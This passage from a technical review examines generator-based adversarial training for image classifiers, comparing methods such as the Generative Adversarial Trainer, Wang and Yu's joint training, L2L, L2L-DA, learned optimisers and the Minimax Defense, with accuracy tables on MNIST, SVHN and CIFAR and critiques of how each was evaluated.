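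If $F(x)_y$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class, the generator's loss is

$$L_G = F(x + G(\Delta))_y + c_g\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2 .$$

The first term rewards perturbations that make the correct answer less probable. The second penalises large perturbations, and the constant $c_g$ sets the strength of the penalty. Perturbation size has no fixed limit, so the generator can change some images more than others. Lee and colleagues regard this as an advantage over FGSM, which changes every image by the same amount regardless of how easily the classifier can be made to misclassify it.

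The weight $c_g$ on the squared perturbation length is hard to set. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and that this falls by 0.5 for each unit of perturbation length $r$. The generator's loss is then $0.9 - 0.5r + c_g r^2$, which is lowest at $r = 0.25/c_g$. With $c_g = 0.5$, this length is 0.5 and the probability falls to 0.65, so the classifier is still right. With $c_g = 0.25$, the length doubles to 1 and the probability falls to 0.4, so the classifier is wrong. Minimising the loss may therefore lead the generator to produce images that are not adversarial examples. Lee and colleagues warn that too low a $c_g$ produces huge perturbations and too high a $c_g$ produces none, and they call the search for a good value crucial.

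Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a batch of images and compute their gradient images from the current classifier.
2. Pass the gradient images through the generator, add the resulting perturbations to the photographs, and classify the altered photographs.
3. Update the generator's weights once to lower $L_G$, leaving the classifier's weights alone.
4. Take another batch, perturb it in the same way, and update the classifier's weights once. The classifier's loss gives equal weight to the cross-entropy on the clean and altered images.

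Lee and colleagues updated the generator once per classifier update because training the generator fully in every round would take a lot of computation and could cause overfitting. They argued that the generator would stay near its optimum if the classifier changed slowly enough. Their learning rates, 0.001 for the classifier and 0.000001 for the generator, do not fit this argument well. They used the Adam optimiser, which makes the typical change to a weight roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the classifier's weights could move about a thousand times as far in each update as the generator's. Jin and colleagues' result on step sizes would support the opposite choice, a fast attacker and a slow defender.

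Both networks are small and use convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The classifier has seven of these layers. The first two have 48 filters each, the next four have 96, and the last has one for each class. Two of the layers each halve the image's width and height, and the network then averages each class's scores over the remaining 8-by-8 grid. The generator has seven convolutional layers of 48 filters and an eighth that outputs three colour channels. A hyperbolic tangent (tanh) then maps each output value to between −1 and 1.

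With these layers, the classifier has about 240,000 weights and the generator about 108,000. But the generator keeps the image at full size throughout, so a pass through it takes nearly four times as many multiplications as a pass through the classifier. This helps explain why training took three to four times as long as adversarial training with a one-step attack. Lee and colleagues note that the amount of computation depends on the size of the generator.

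The clearest result concerns clean accuracy. Averaged over 50 runs on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.48 |
| Random perturbations | 77.59 |
| One-step adversarial training, $L_2$ | 77.99 |
| One-step adversarial training, $L_\infty$ | 78.12 |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | 78.49 |
| Generative Adversarial Trainer | 80.33 |
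| Generative Adversarial Trainer with dropout | 81.62 |

On CIFAR-100, the trainer raised clean accuracy from 44.32% to 50.44%. Training against strong attacks usually lowers it. When Mądry and colleagues trained a small residual network (ResNet) with PGD, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.7% to 79.4%. Lee and colleagues chose the settings for each method that gave the best accuracy on held-out images, so the perturbations in their comparison were probably mild. Their results show convincingly that the generator helps a small network generalise to new photographs.

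The evidence for robustness is much weaker, because they tested the classifier only with one-step gradient attacks limited by the $L_2$ norm. They computed some attacks on the classifier itself and others on a separate undefended network. Their classifier was more accurate under these attacks than one trained against FGSM. These results don't rule out that it would collapse under PGD, as Robey and colleagues' FGSM-trained network did.

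### One objective for both networks

Wang and Yu had two criticisms of this design. First, the generator's input is computed from the classifier, so every change to the classifier's weights also changes that input, which complicates the relationship between the two sets of updates. Second, the two networks have different objectives. The generator minimises a probability plus a size penalty, while the classifier minimises a cross-entropy, so their training does not correspond to a single minimax problem.

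In their own design, the generator takes the photograph as input and both networks play for

$$F(\theta,\phi) = \sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_i L(\theta, x_i + \varepsilon G_\phi(x_i), y_i).$$

Training adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to lower $F$ and the generator's parameters $\phi$ to raise it. The generator affects only the second sum, the loss on the altered images. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two sums, and Wang and Yu set it to 1.

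A tanh in the generator's last layer keeps each output value between −1 and 1, and multiplying by $\varepsilon$ keeps every pixel change within the budget. This removes the need for a size penalty or a search for $c_g$. The generator still uses one set of weights for all images, so the loss the classifier is trained to reduce is still only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

For CIFAR-10 and the Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a collection of digits cropped from street photographs, the classifier was a ResNet with 16 to 64 filters per layer. The generator reduced the image to an 8-by-8 grid with 256 channels, passed it through six residual blocks, and enlarged it to full size. Those six blocks contain about 7 million weights, compared with fewer than 300,000 in the whole classifier. One pass through the generator takes roughly ten times as much arithmetic as one pass through the classifier,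 so training the generator is likely to take more computation than the ten classifier passes of PGD training.

*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) uses a generator for a different reason, which is that perturbations from many-step gradient attacks tend to resemble one another. It feeds the generator random noise to make them more varied. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), the attack network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel's change. The classifier trains on random samples from that distribution, which give it many different perturbations of the same image.

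### Keeping the generator strong enough

When Wang and Yu updated both networks once per batch, the classifier tended to overpower the generator. At times the generator seemed unable to improve, although further gradient steps would have made it stronger. A classifier trained against such a generator learns to resist an attacker that is weaker than it could have been.

Their first remedy was to give the generator five gradient steps for every classifier step, all on the same batch of 64 images. Reusing the batch lets the generator find damaging perturbations for those images before the classifier trains on them. On MNIST, they found that even more generator training improved robustness, and used 25 generator steps for each classifier step, in five rounds of five.

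The second remedy changes the classifier's objective to

$$F(\theta,\phi) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_\phi F(\theta,\phi)\|^2 ,$$

which has the same form as Hamm and Mehra's penalty. Wang and Yu added the term to stop the two networks from zigzagging, with the generator undoing each of the classifier's improvements in its next few steps. At a saddle point the gradient $\nabla_\phi F$ is zero, so the penalty does not move the solution.

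The game $f = \theta\phi$ shows the penalty's effect. Without the penalty, alternating steps of size 1 return to their starting point every six rounds. Since $\nabla_\phi f = \theta$, the penalty is $\gamma\theta^2/2$, and the defender replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \phi - \gamma\theta$. The attacker still replaces $\phi$ with $\phi + \theta$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the pair $(\theta, \phi)$ moves from $(1,1)$ to $(-0.5, 0.5)$, $(-0.75, -0.25)$, $(-0.125, -0.375)$ and $(0.3125, -0.0625)$, spiralling towards the saddle point $(0,0)$. Wang and Yu used $\gamma = 0.01$ on all their datasets, which would shrink the spiral in this toy game by only about 0.5% per round.

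Computing the penalty's gradient exactly requires second derivatives, which Wang and Yu found faster to approximate. They moved the generator's weights a tenth of a normal step in the direction that raises the loss, recomputed the classifier's gradient, and measured how much it had changed. They reported that the penalty was enough to stabilise training without a similar term for the generator. However, they gave no accuracies for training without the penalty, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

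A weak generator can set training back as well as slow it down. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* that a perturbation far from the worst one can give the classifier a gradient update that raises the worst-case loss, and that training may end up in a cycle.

### Accuracy under white-box attacks

Wang and Yu compared joint training with PGD training and with ensemble adversarial training. Ensemble adversarial training expands the training set with adversarial examples computed on a fixed, undefended network. The PGD attack took ten steps, and all budgets are on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

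Accuracy under white-box attacks (%):

| Dataset and budget | Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.40 | 23.70 | 0.00 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ensemble | 98.65 | 2.52 | 0.00 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 98.70 | 95.46 | 92.92 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Joint | 99.32 | 94.66 | 87.09 |
| SVHN, 0.05 | Ensemble | 95.30 | 79.16 | 2.74 |
| SVHN, 0.05 | Joint | 96.34 | 91.51 | 37.97 |
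| CIFAR-10, 8/256 | Ordinary | 91.59 | 57.31 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/256 | Ensemble | 87.17 | 57.91 | 11.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/256 | PGD | 75.30 | 47.63 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/256 | Joint | 91.08 | 72.81 | 44.28 |

Joint training gives some white-box resistance, while ordinary training and training on fixed adversarial examples mostly do not. On MNIST, its accuracy under attack came within six percentage points of that of PGD training. Both accuracies would probably fall if the attack used more steps and restarts. Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy of their own MNIST network fell from 93.2% under 40-step PGD with one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

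On SVHN, PGD training again did best under the PGD attack. The jointly trained classifier's accuracy was 91.51% under FGSM but 37.97% under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have made it look nearly as accurate as on clean images. FGSM examples computed on a separate PGD-trained network lowered its accuracy to 75.34%, so they were more effective than FGSM examples computed with full knowledge of the classifier. This is a symptom of gradient masking, at least against one-step attacks.

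The result most favourable to joint training is on CIFAR-10, where the jointly trained classifier beat the PGD-trained one by three points under PGD and by almost 16 points on clean images. But the PGD-trained network was a weak baseline. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports a PGD-trained ResNet-18 with 82.52% accuracy on clean images and 53.58% under a ten-step attack with five restarts.

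Published accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255 (%):

| Source | Network | Training method | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yu | Small ResNet | Joint | 91.08 | 44.28 (10 steps) |
| Wang and Yu | Small ResNet | PGD | 75.30 | 41.16 (10 steps) |
| Mądry and colleagues | Small ResNet | PGD | 79.4 | 47.1 (7 steps), 43.7 (20 steps) |
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.52 | 53.58 (10 steps) |
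| Wang and Yu | Wide ResNet | Joint | 91.32 | 49.55 (10 steps) |
| Wang and Yu | Wide ResNet | PGD | 83.50 | 60.15 (10 steps) |
| Mądry and colleagues | Wide ResNet | PGD | 87.3 | 50.0 (7 steps), 45.8 (20 steps) |
| Pang and colleagues | Wide ResNet | PGD | 86.07 | 56.60 (10 steps) |

One possible reason for the weak baseline is weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. Pang and colleagues, who used 0.0005 by default, found that a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Wang and Yu used 0.00001 for both PGD training and joint training on CIFAR-10. Network size also matters, and Wang and Yu attributed the low clean accuracy to a network too small to learn both clean images and hard adversarial examples.

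Comparisons between papers are rough because the networks and attacks differ. The 60.15% for the wide PGD-trained network is higher than the figure from Pang and colleagues, whose attack had more restarts. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two wide networks that Wang and Yu trained themselves and attacked in the same way. PGD training was ahead by more than ten points under PGD attack, but joint training was almost eight points better on clean images. Joint training's advantage under white-box attack disappeared once the classifier was large enough.

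Even the advantage on the small network is uncertain. In a separate experiment on different generators, Wang and Yu again trained the small ResNet against an image-input generator with 64 base filters, as in the main comparison. This time the classifier was 33.38% accurate under PGD, compared with 44.28% in the main comparison and 41.16% for the PGD-trained baseline. They do not explain the 11-point drop, but they say that step sizes and the number of updates seemed to affect the outcome more than the generator's architecture did. The size of the drop suggests that the method is sensitive to such choices.

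### Transfer attacks

Wang and Yu's main claim concerns transfer attacks. To test it, they trained a second copy of each classifier from a different random start, computed FGSM and PGD examples on the copies, and tried those examples on the original classifiers. The PGD examples were usually more damaging.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD examples computed on another network (%):

| Classifier attacked | Examples from an undefended network | Examples from a PGD-trained network | Examples from a jointly trained network |
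|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 22.88 | 75.06 | 55.34 |
| Small, ensemble training | 85.19 | 67.41 | 70.98 |
| Small, PGD training | 74.23 | 55.72 | 73.09 |
| Small, joint training | 79.48 | 74.04 | 66.74 |
| Wide, ordinary training | 9.14 | 82.82 | 45.16 |
| Wide, PGD training | 82.96 | 68.82 | 78.59 |
| Wide, joint training | 81.65 | 76.00 | 62.71 |

For the small network, these results support the claim. Joint training beat PGD training against examples from two of the three sources, and its lowest accuracy was 66.74%, compared with 55.72% for PGD training. Part of the difference comes from clean accuracy, since the PGD-trained network misclassified almost a quarter of the unaltered photographs.

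An attacker can try several source networks and keep whichever works best, so the lowest accuracy in each row is the most informative. By that measure, ensemble training, at 67.41%, did slightly better than joint training on the small network, although its adversarial examples came from a fixed network. On the wide network, PGD training was ahead by 68.82% to 62.71%. The ranking also differed on the other datasets. On MNIST, the lowest accuracies were 95.24% for joint training, 95.01% for PGD training and 88.12% for ensemble training. On SVHN, they were 57.52% for joint training and 54.81% for ensemble training. Wang and Yu concluded that the experiments did not settle whether a changing attacker or a fixed set of examples gives better protection against transfer attacks.

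In most of these tests, the most damaging examples came from a network trained by the same method as the classifier under attack. Wang and Yu suggest that keeping the training method secret could be an important part of the defence. If the attacker never thought of joint training, the wide jointly trained classifier's lowest accuracy would be 76.00% instead of 62.71%. This protection is fragile because an attacker who suspects the method can use it to train their own network, as the experimenters did.

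### A new generator against the finished classifier

If joint training had fully worked, the final classifier would resist any generator of the kind it trained against, including one trained from scratch. Wang and Yu tested this by freezing the weights of their small CIFAR-10 classifiers and training new generators against them.

A new generator of the usual design reduced the jointly trained classifier's accuracy from 91.08% to 53.68%. The undefended network's accuracy fell from 91.59% to 6.08%, and the PGD-trained network's fell only from 75.30% to 71.26%. The most effective of the four generator designs lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 70.15%. PGD training thus gave better protection against trained generators than training against a generator did, even though the PGD-trained network had not been trained against one.

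*GENADA* (2026) trains attack generators against fixed time-series classifiers. It includes a theorem that bounds a generator's loss of attack quality by two errors, one from the limits of the generator's architecture and one from incomplete training. The drop to 53.68% suggests that the generator in the game was incompletely trained, since the new generator had the same architecture but learned against a fixed target.

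The same concern appears in research on interpreting language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes training against a set of adversarial values that persists from batch to batch, which saves computation but might leave the adversary stuck at a poor solution. For evaluation, the researchers therefore start a new adversary on every batch and give it more steps than in training. The ten-step PGD attack on the jointly trained classifier also starts from scratch on every image. The classifier's accuracy under this attack is 44.28%, even lower than under the new generator.

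## What does the generator need to see?

In joint training, a generator that receives only the photograph gets no direct information about the classifier's current weights. It adapts to them only through its own training, and each classifier update makes some of that training outdated. A generator that also receives the input gradient gets current information about the classifier with every image.

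In the two-pixel example, suppose a generator has learned to add $(-0.15, +0.15)$ to the image $(0.6, 0.4)$, which fools a linear classifier with weights $(1, -1)$. Training then changes the weights to $(-1, 2)$. The clean image still scores 0.2, but the old perturbation now raises the score to 0.65, further from misclassification. The attacker needs the opposite perturbation, $(+0.15, -0.15)$, which lowers the score to −0.25. An image-only generator will keep adding the old perturbation until further training corrects it. A generator that has learned to follow the signs of the input gradient will switch at once, because those signs have changed from $(-, +)$ to $(+, -)$.

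### Image only, one gradient or two

Jiang and colleagues compared these inputs using a method they call learning to learn (L2L). They treat the generator as a replacement for PGD, with an update rule that comes from training instead of being fixed in advance. They built three attackers:

- The image-only attacker receives the photograph $x$ and outputs a perturbation.
- The gradient attacker receives the photograph and its input gradient, stacked together.
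- The two-step attacker applies the gradient attacker twice, with a new gradient the second time.

If $g_\phi$ is the generator, the two-step attacker computes

$$\delta_1 = g_\phi\big(x, \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big), \qquad x_1 = x + \delta_1,$$

$$\delta_2 = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_1 + g_\phi\big(x_1, \nabla_x L(\theta, x_1, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each pixel's change to the budget. The second gradient matters because the best direction at $x_1$ may differ from the best direction at $x$. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two steps because training has to backpropagate through every step.

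All three attackers use the same basic network. It has a convolutional layer with 64 filters, then residual blocks with 128, 256 and 128 channels, then a convolutional layer that outputs the three colour channels. The filters are 3 by 3 pixels, and no layer shrinks the image. A final tanh enforces the budget, as in Wang and Yu's generator.

With the gradient attacker, each batch requires three forward passes. The first runs the clean images through the classifier to get the loss, and backpropagation then computes the input gradients. The second runs the generator to produce the perturbations. The third runs the altered images through the classifier to get the loss on them. The generator's update raises this loss, and the classifier's update lowers it. The classifier's loss has no separate term for clean images.

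The classifier was WRN-34-10, a 34-layer ResNet with ten times the usual number of filters. Jiang and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, on a single graphics card. They ran each method five times and reported the worst result.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (%), and training time:

| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | CW | Seconds per epoch |
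|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.30 | 47.04 | – | – | 1,310.8 |
| L2L, image only | 94.53 | 0.01 | – | – | 293.7 |
| L2L, one gradient | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 | 53.50 | 617.5 |
| L2L, two gradients | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 57.07 | 805.1 |

The image-only version gave no protection. With one gradient, L2L beat PGD training by four points in less than half the time, and a second gradient added three more points. At these speeds, 100 epochs take about 36 hours with PGD training, 22 hours with L2L using two gradients, and 17 hours with L2L using one.

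Jiang and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 baseline for PGD training from Mądry's group instead of training their own, which weakens the comparison with L2L. Pang and colleagues' PGD-trained wide network was 56.60% accurate under a ten-step attack, so the L2L networks may have no advantage over a good baseline. The CIFAR-100 results are more informative because Jiang and colleagues trained that baseline themselves. Under 100-step PGD, accuracy was 22.06% for PGD training, 26.69% for L2L with one gradient and 29.75% for L2L with two.

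The trained generators were also strong attackers. The one-gradient generator lowered its own classifier's accuracy to 49.68%, further than 20-step PGD did with twenty gradients. When Jiang and colleagues tried 100,000 random perturbations of each test image, the same classifier was still 82.67% accurate. Random search found far fewer errors than the gradient attacks, as expected if gradients help an attacker.

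The benefit of a second gradient depends on the generator's design. Jiang and colleagues also tested a "slim" generator that halves the image's width and height internally, which cut the time per epoch from about 620 to 480 seconds. With this generator, the one-gradient classifier was 53.02% accurate under 20-step PGD and the two-gradient classifier 46.12%. Under CW, the accuracies were 42.72% and 40.82%. The one-gradient classifier was therefore about ten points less accurate under CW than under PGD, whereas the full-size version had been more accurate under CW. Jiang and colleagues describe the slim generator as less stable but do not explain this reversal.

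They also combined the gradient attacker with adversarial interpolation training, which perturbs each image by comparing its internal features with those of a second image, and softens its label. The generator received the gradient of the feature similarity rather than of the loss. Adding it raised accuracy under 100-step CW from 61.69% to 73.46%. These accuracies are much higher than those in the table, but they also vary more with the attack. Without the generator, interpolation training scored 75.33% under 20-step PGD, almost 14 points more than under 100-step CW.

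### Why did one image-only generator work and another fail?

The 0.01% for the image-only attacker is far below the 44.28% that Wang and Yu reported for a classifier trained against an image-only generator, though the budgets were almost identical. Their classifier was smaller, but size does not explain the gap, since their wide ResNet reached 49.55%.

The attacks differed in strength. Jiang and colleagues used 20 PGD steps of about a tenth of the budget, starting very close to the clean image, while Wang and Yu used ten larger steps from a random start. More steps could account for part of the gap, but the two classifiers also behaved differently under simpler attacks:

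| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Wang and Yu, small | Wang and Yu, wide | L2L, image only (slim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.81 | 73.77 | 28.44 |
| PGD examples from an undefended network | 79.48 | 81.65 | 25.95 |

The slim image-only version was also 0.01% accurate under 20-step PGD. Both groups used ten PGD steps in the transfer test, so the number of steps cannot explain the 50-point gap there. Most likely, training had gone differently.

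Wang and Yu updated the generator five times for each classifier step, but L2L's image-only version must have used fewer updates, because five would have taken longer than its measured training time. Jiang and colleagues measured 106.5 seconds for an ordinary training epoch and 293.7 for an image-only L2L epoch, so all the work involving the generator added only 187 seconds. Each generator step needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. Even if those passes took only two-thirds as long as an ordinary training step, five generator steps per classifier step would add about 355 seconds per epoch.

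Wang and Yu also used a gradient penalty, while Jiang and colleagues did not. Jiang and colleagues report that unstable training severely affected the image-only attacker. This is consistent with the penalty having helped, but does not establish that it did.

The third difference, the loss on clean images, is a less likely cause. Wang and Yu included it. Jiang and colleagues left it out, which should, if anything, have focused the L2L classifier's training more on altered images. Yet that classifier was 94.53% accurate on clean images, about what ordinary training gives. Its generator's perturbations were probably so harmless, or so easy to recognise, that the classifier learned to handle them without becoming robust.

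An undertrained generator therefore looks like the best explanation, but neither group changed these settings one at a time. They also didn't compare a gradient-fed generator given five steps per batch with an image-only generator trained for equally long. So it is unknown whether an image-only generator needs the gradient or just more training.

Wang and Yu have some evidence that the input matters less than L2L suggests. When they trained generators against a fixed, undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the input made a large difference to the attack. Accuracy fell to 6.08% when the generator received images, 11.17% when it received only the class label and 45.27% when it received only random noise. The input mattered much less when they trained new classifiers jointly with these generators. Accuracy under PGD was then 33.38% with images, 37.70% with labels and 35.16% with noise, so the generator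 that received images did not produce the most robust classifier. Wang and Yu suggest that the generators' later layers, which were very similar, may have led training to similar solutions.

### Adding noise and repetition

A generator that always gives the same output for an image shows the classifier only one perturbation of it at a time. In *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) extended L2L to produce stronger and more varied attacks. Their L2L-DA generator receives random noise as well as the image and its gradient, so it can perturb the same image in different ways. It builds up each perturbation recursively over several applications, and a diversity loss encourages its output to vary with the noise.

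*l2l da* (2019), the code that Jang and colleagues released, applies the generator ten times per image and uses eight random numbers as noise. The weight on the diversity loss is 0.02 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier is ResNet-20, a small network that starts from weights already trained on clean images. According to the instructions, Jang and colleagues stopped training early based on test performance, which tends to inflate the accuracy measured on the same test images.

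Jang and colleagues reported that their classifiers were more robust than those from earlier methods. Their best CIFAR-10 accuracies, as quoted in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, were 78.91% on clean images, 39.69% under ten-step PGD, 38.39% under 100-step PGD and 37.75% under 100-step CW. These are well below L2L's accuracies in the first table, but their classifier was far smaller, so we can't tell from these results which generator is better.

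### A learned optimiser with 120 weights

Xiong and Hsieh argued in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) that image generators such as L2L-DA's have too many weights, which makes a minimax game even harder to train. They proposed a much smaller attacker that handles each pixel separately and receives only the current gradient for that pixel, not the image.

The attacker is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory $h$ consists of ten numbers for each pixel. At every step, the network replaces $h$ with $\tanh(Ug + Wh)$, where $g$ is the pixel's gradient, and computes the change to the pixel as $\tanh(Vh)$. $U$ and $V$ have ten weights each and $W$ has 100, and all pixels share these 120 weights. The memory lets the size and direction of a step depend on earlier gradients, whereas PGD always moves by the same amount. Xiong and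 Hsieh left out the constant terms that such networks usually include, because these would keep changing the image after it had reached a point of maximum loss.

The attacker takes ten steps per image, like the PGD attack it replaces. It is trained to raise a weighted sum of the losses after each step. The weight is 1 for the first step and 10 for the tenth, so the final loss counts most.

Xiong and Hsieh trained CIFAR-10 classifiers separately with this attacker, with ordinary PGD and with Jang and colleagues' code at its recommended settings. They used VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, and a wide ResNet, and attacked both with ten-step and 100-step PGD, 100-step CW, L2L-DA's generator and their own learned optimiser.

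Lowest accuracy under the five attacks on CIFAR-10 (%), with training times for VGG-16:

| Attacker used in training | Weights in attacker | Seconds per epoch | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, lowest | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | 122.24 | 81.11 | 40.75 | 86.28 | 45.13 |
| L2L-DA | 500,944 | 1,972.41 | 77.47 | 34.27 | 85.30 | 44.19 |
| Learned optimiser | 120 | 268.50 | 81.22 | 42.89 | 85.92 | 45.98 |

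L2L-DA took 16 times as long as PGD training and gave lower accuracies on both networks. Its recommended settings came from a different classifier, ResNet-20, so better tuning might have helped. Even so, the results are evidence against the hope that a generator saves computation. L2L was faster than PGD training because it used one or two gradients per image instead of ten, but L2L-DA lost that advantage because it applied a large generator ten times.

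The learned optimiser improved on PGD training by about two points on VGG-16 and less than one on the wide ResNet. It took 2.2 times as long, and Xiong and Hsieh did not test whether PGD training would catch up if it used the extra time for more steps. They also combined the learned optimiser with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on clean and altered images. On the wide ResNet, this raised the lowest accuracy from 52.68% to 54.11%, so changing the training objective made a bigger difference there than changing the optimiser.

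As an attack, the learned optimiser converged quickly. It reduced the PGD-trained VGG-16's accuracy to 41.07% in ten steps, compared with 42.32% for ten-step PGD and 40.75% for 100-step PGD. With 40 steps it reached 40.70%, although it had trained with only ten. Each pixel's recent gradients were evidently enough for a strong attack, even without the image.

### A generator that receives only noise

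Baytaş and Deb took the opposite approach in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*. Their generator receives 640 random numbers, but not the image or the gradient. They argue that a generator that depends on one image or its gradient may overfit to a particular subtle perturbation, while noise helps it explore.

The generator's first layer turns the random numbers into an 8-by-8 grid with 64 channels, and three convolutional layers enlarge this grid into a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels. Almost all of the roughly 2.7 million weights are in the first layer. The output is clipped to the budget instead of passed through a tanh, because the tanh pushed most pixel changes to the maximum and made the perturbations less varied.

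The generator also has a different aim. It is trained to increase the optimal transport distance between the features of a batch of clean images and those of the altered batch, rather than the classification loss. An image's features are the 640 numbers that represent it in the classifier's last hidden layer. The optimal transport distance is the smallest total squared distance between matched points, over all ways of matching one set of points to the other. The classifier is trained to reduce this distance while also learning to label the altered images correctly.

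Because the distance compares whole batches, it can miss errors that matter. Suppose two clean images have features at 0 and 10, and a perturbation moves the first to 9 and the second to 1. Each image has moved by 9 and may now look like the other class. But optimal transport matches 0 with 1 and 10 with 9, a distance of only 1 each. The swap therefore adds little to the generator's objective, even though an attacker would want it.

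Baytaş and Deb trained a wide ResNet on three datasets with a budget of 8/255. They trained their own PGD baselines on CIFAR-100 and SVHN but took most of the CIFAR-10 baseline figures from earlier work.

Accuracy of classifiers trained against the noise-fed generator and against PGD (%):

| Attack | CIFAR-10, noise-fed | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, noise-fed | CIFAR-100, PGD | SVHN, noise-fed | SVHN, PGD |
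|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17 | 87.25 | 76.32 | 59.78 | 95.50 | 90.74 |
| FGSM | 79.99 | 62.64 | 51.63 | 32.70 | 80.37 | 64.50 |
| 10-step PGD | 65.24 | 47.33 | 49.15 | 23.49 | 67.13 | 44.23 |
| 100-step PGD | 48.62 | 45.29 | 45.79 | 22.44 | 53.98 | 40.37 |
| 100-step CW | 27.54 | 46.54 | 38.25 | 22.87 | 46.33 | 41.60 |
| AdvGAN | 72.44 | 84.98 | 54.52 | 55.39 | 82.67 | 88.10 |

On CIFAR-10, the ranking depends on the attack. The noise-fed method is 17 points ahead under FGSM, three points ahead under 100-step PGD and 19 points behind under 100-step CW. Its accuracy fell from 41.21% to 27.54% when the CW attack was lengthened from 20 to 100 steps, while the PGD-trained network lost less than half a point. A longer attack would probably find more errors, so 27.54% may be well above the true robust accuracy.

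The method did better than PGD training on the other two datasets, even under CW. But its accuracy under CW was strangely higher on CIFAR-100, with 100 classes (38.25%), than with ten classes (27.54%). More classes should make the task harder, so the attack may have missed many errors on CIFAR-100. Against AdvGAN, a generator trained from scratch against each finished classifier, PGD training did better on all three datasets, as it had in Wang and Yu's similar test.

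The generator may not be the main source of the robustness. When Baytaş and Deb removed the transport distance from the classifier's loss, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD fell from 57.50% to 24.55%. When they kept it in the classifier's loss but trained the generator to raise cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 52.01%. They did not test a classifier trained with the transport distance and random noise instead of a generator, which would have shown how much the generator contributed.

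A generator can also produce varied perturbations if it takes the image as input and its output is random. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), a generator receives the image and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a distribution, from which perturbations are sampled during training. The generator replaces a separate search for the best distribution around each image, which took too much computation. Baytaş and Deb describe the resulting classifiers as less robust than the best available but more consistent across different attacks.

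### Generators from 2025 and 2026

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* also uses a generator that outputs a distribution, but adds the correct label to its input. For MNIST, the generator extracts features from the digit with convolutional layers, adds a learned representation of the label and turns the result back into an image-sized perturbation. The label indicates which answer the attacker wants the classifier not to give. Neither the image nor the label contains information about the classifier's current weights, so the generator still has to adapt to changes in the classifier through its own training.

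Other recent generators repeat their attack without taking gradients as input, and they attack fixed classifiers instead of training robust ones. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) gives its generator the original image and the latest altered version, so each new perturbation can build on the last without straying too far from the original. *GENADA*, which attacks time-series classifiers, gives its generator only the generator's latest output. To save computation, its training can update the generator through only the last few repetitions, such as the last two of six. Gradient inputs are less necessary against a fixed classifier, because what the generator learns about the classifier in training is still true during the attack.

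## How does the Minimax Defense make a GAN's discriminator the classifier?

Unlike the generators described so far, which attack the classifier, the generator in the Minimax Defense is an autoencoder, a network that takes in an image and outputs a redrawn version of the same size. The discriminator then classifies the redrawn version. The system processes every image this way, whether or not someone has altered it, and does not try to detect attacks.

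*AutoGAN* (Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov, 2018) introduced an earlier system that applied the idea to a smaller problem, telling handwritten 3s from 7s. The Minimax Defense extends the idea to all ten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs.

### Two labels for every class

An ordinary GAN discriminator chooses between two answers, real and generated. With $K$ classes, the Minimax discriminator has $2K$ labels, one "Real" and one "Fake" for each class. On MNIST that makes 20 labels, from Real-0 and Fake-0 to Real-9 and Fake-9. Real-3 means an original picture of a 3, and Fake-3 means a 3 that the generator has redrawn. To classify an image $x$, the system adds the two probabilities for each class,

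$$P(k \mid x) = D_{\text{Real-}k}(G(x)) + D_{\text{Fake-}k}(G(x)),$$

and picks the class with the highest total.

Suppose an attacker has altered a handwritten 3 so that an ordinary classifier would call it an 8. The generator redraws the digit, and the discriminator outputs 20 probabilities. The numbers here are invented:

| | Real | Fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
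| The other eight digits together | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The most probable single label is Real-8, but the class with the highest total is 3, so the system classifies the image correctly. The split between Real-3 and Fake-3 doesn't affect this result. If more training moved 0.20 from Fake-3 to Real-3, the total for 3 would still be 0.58.

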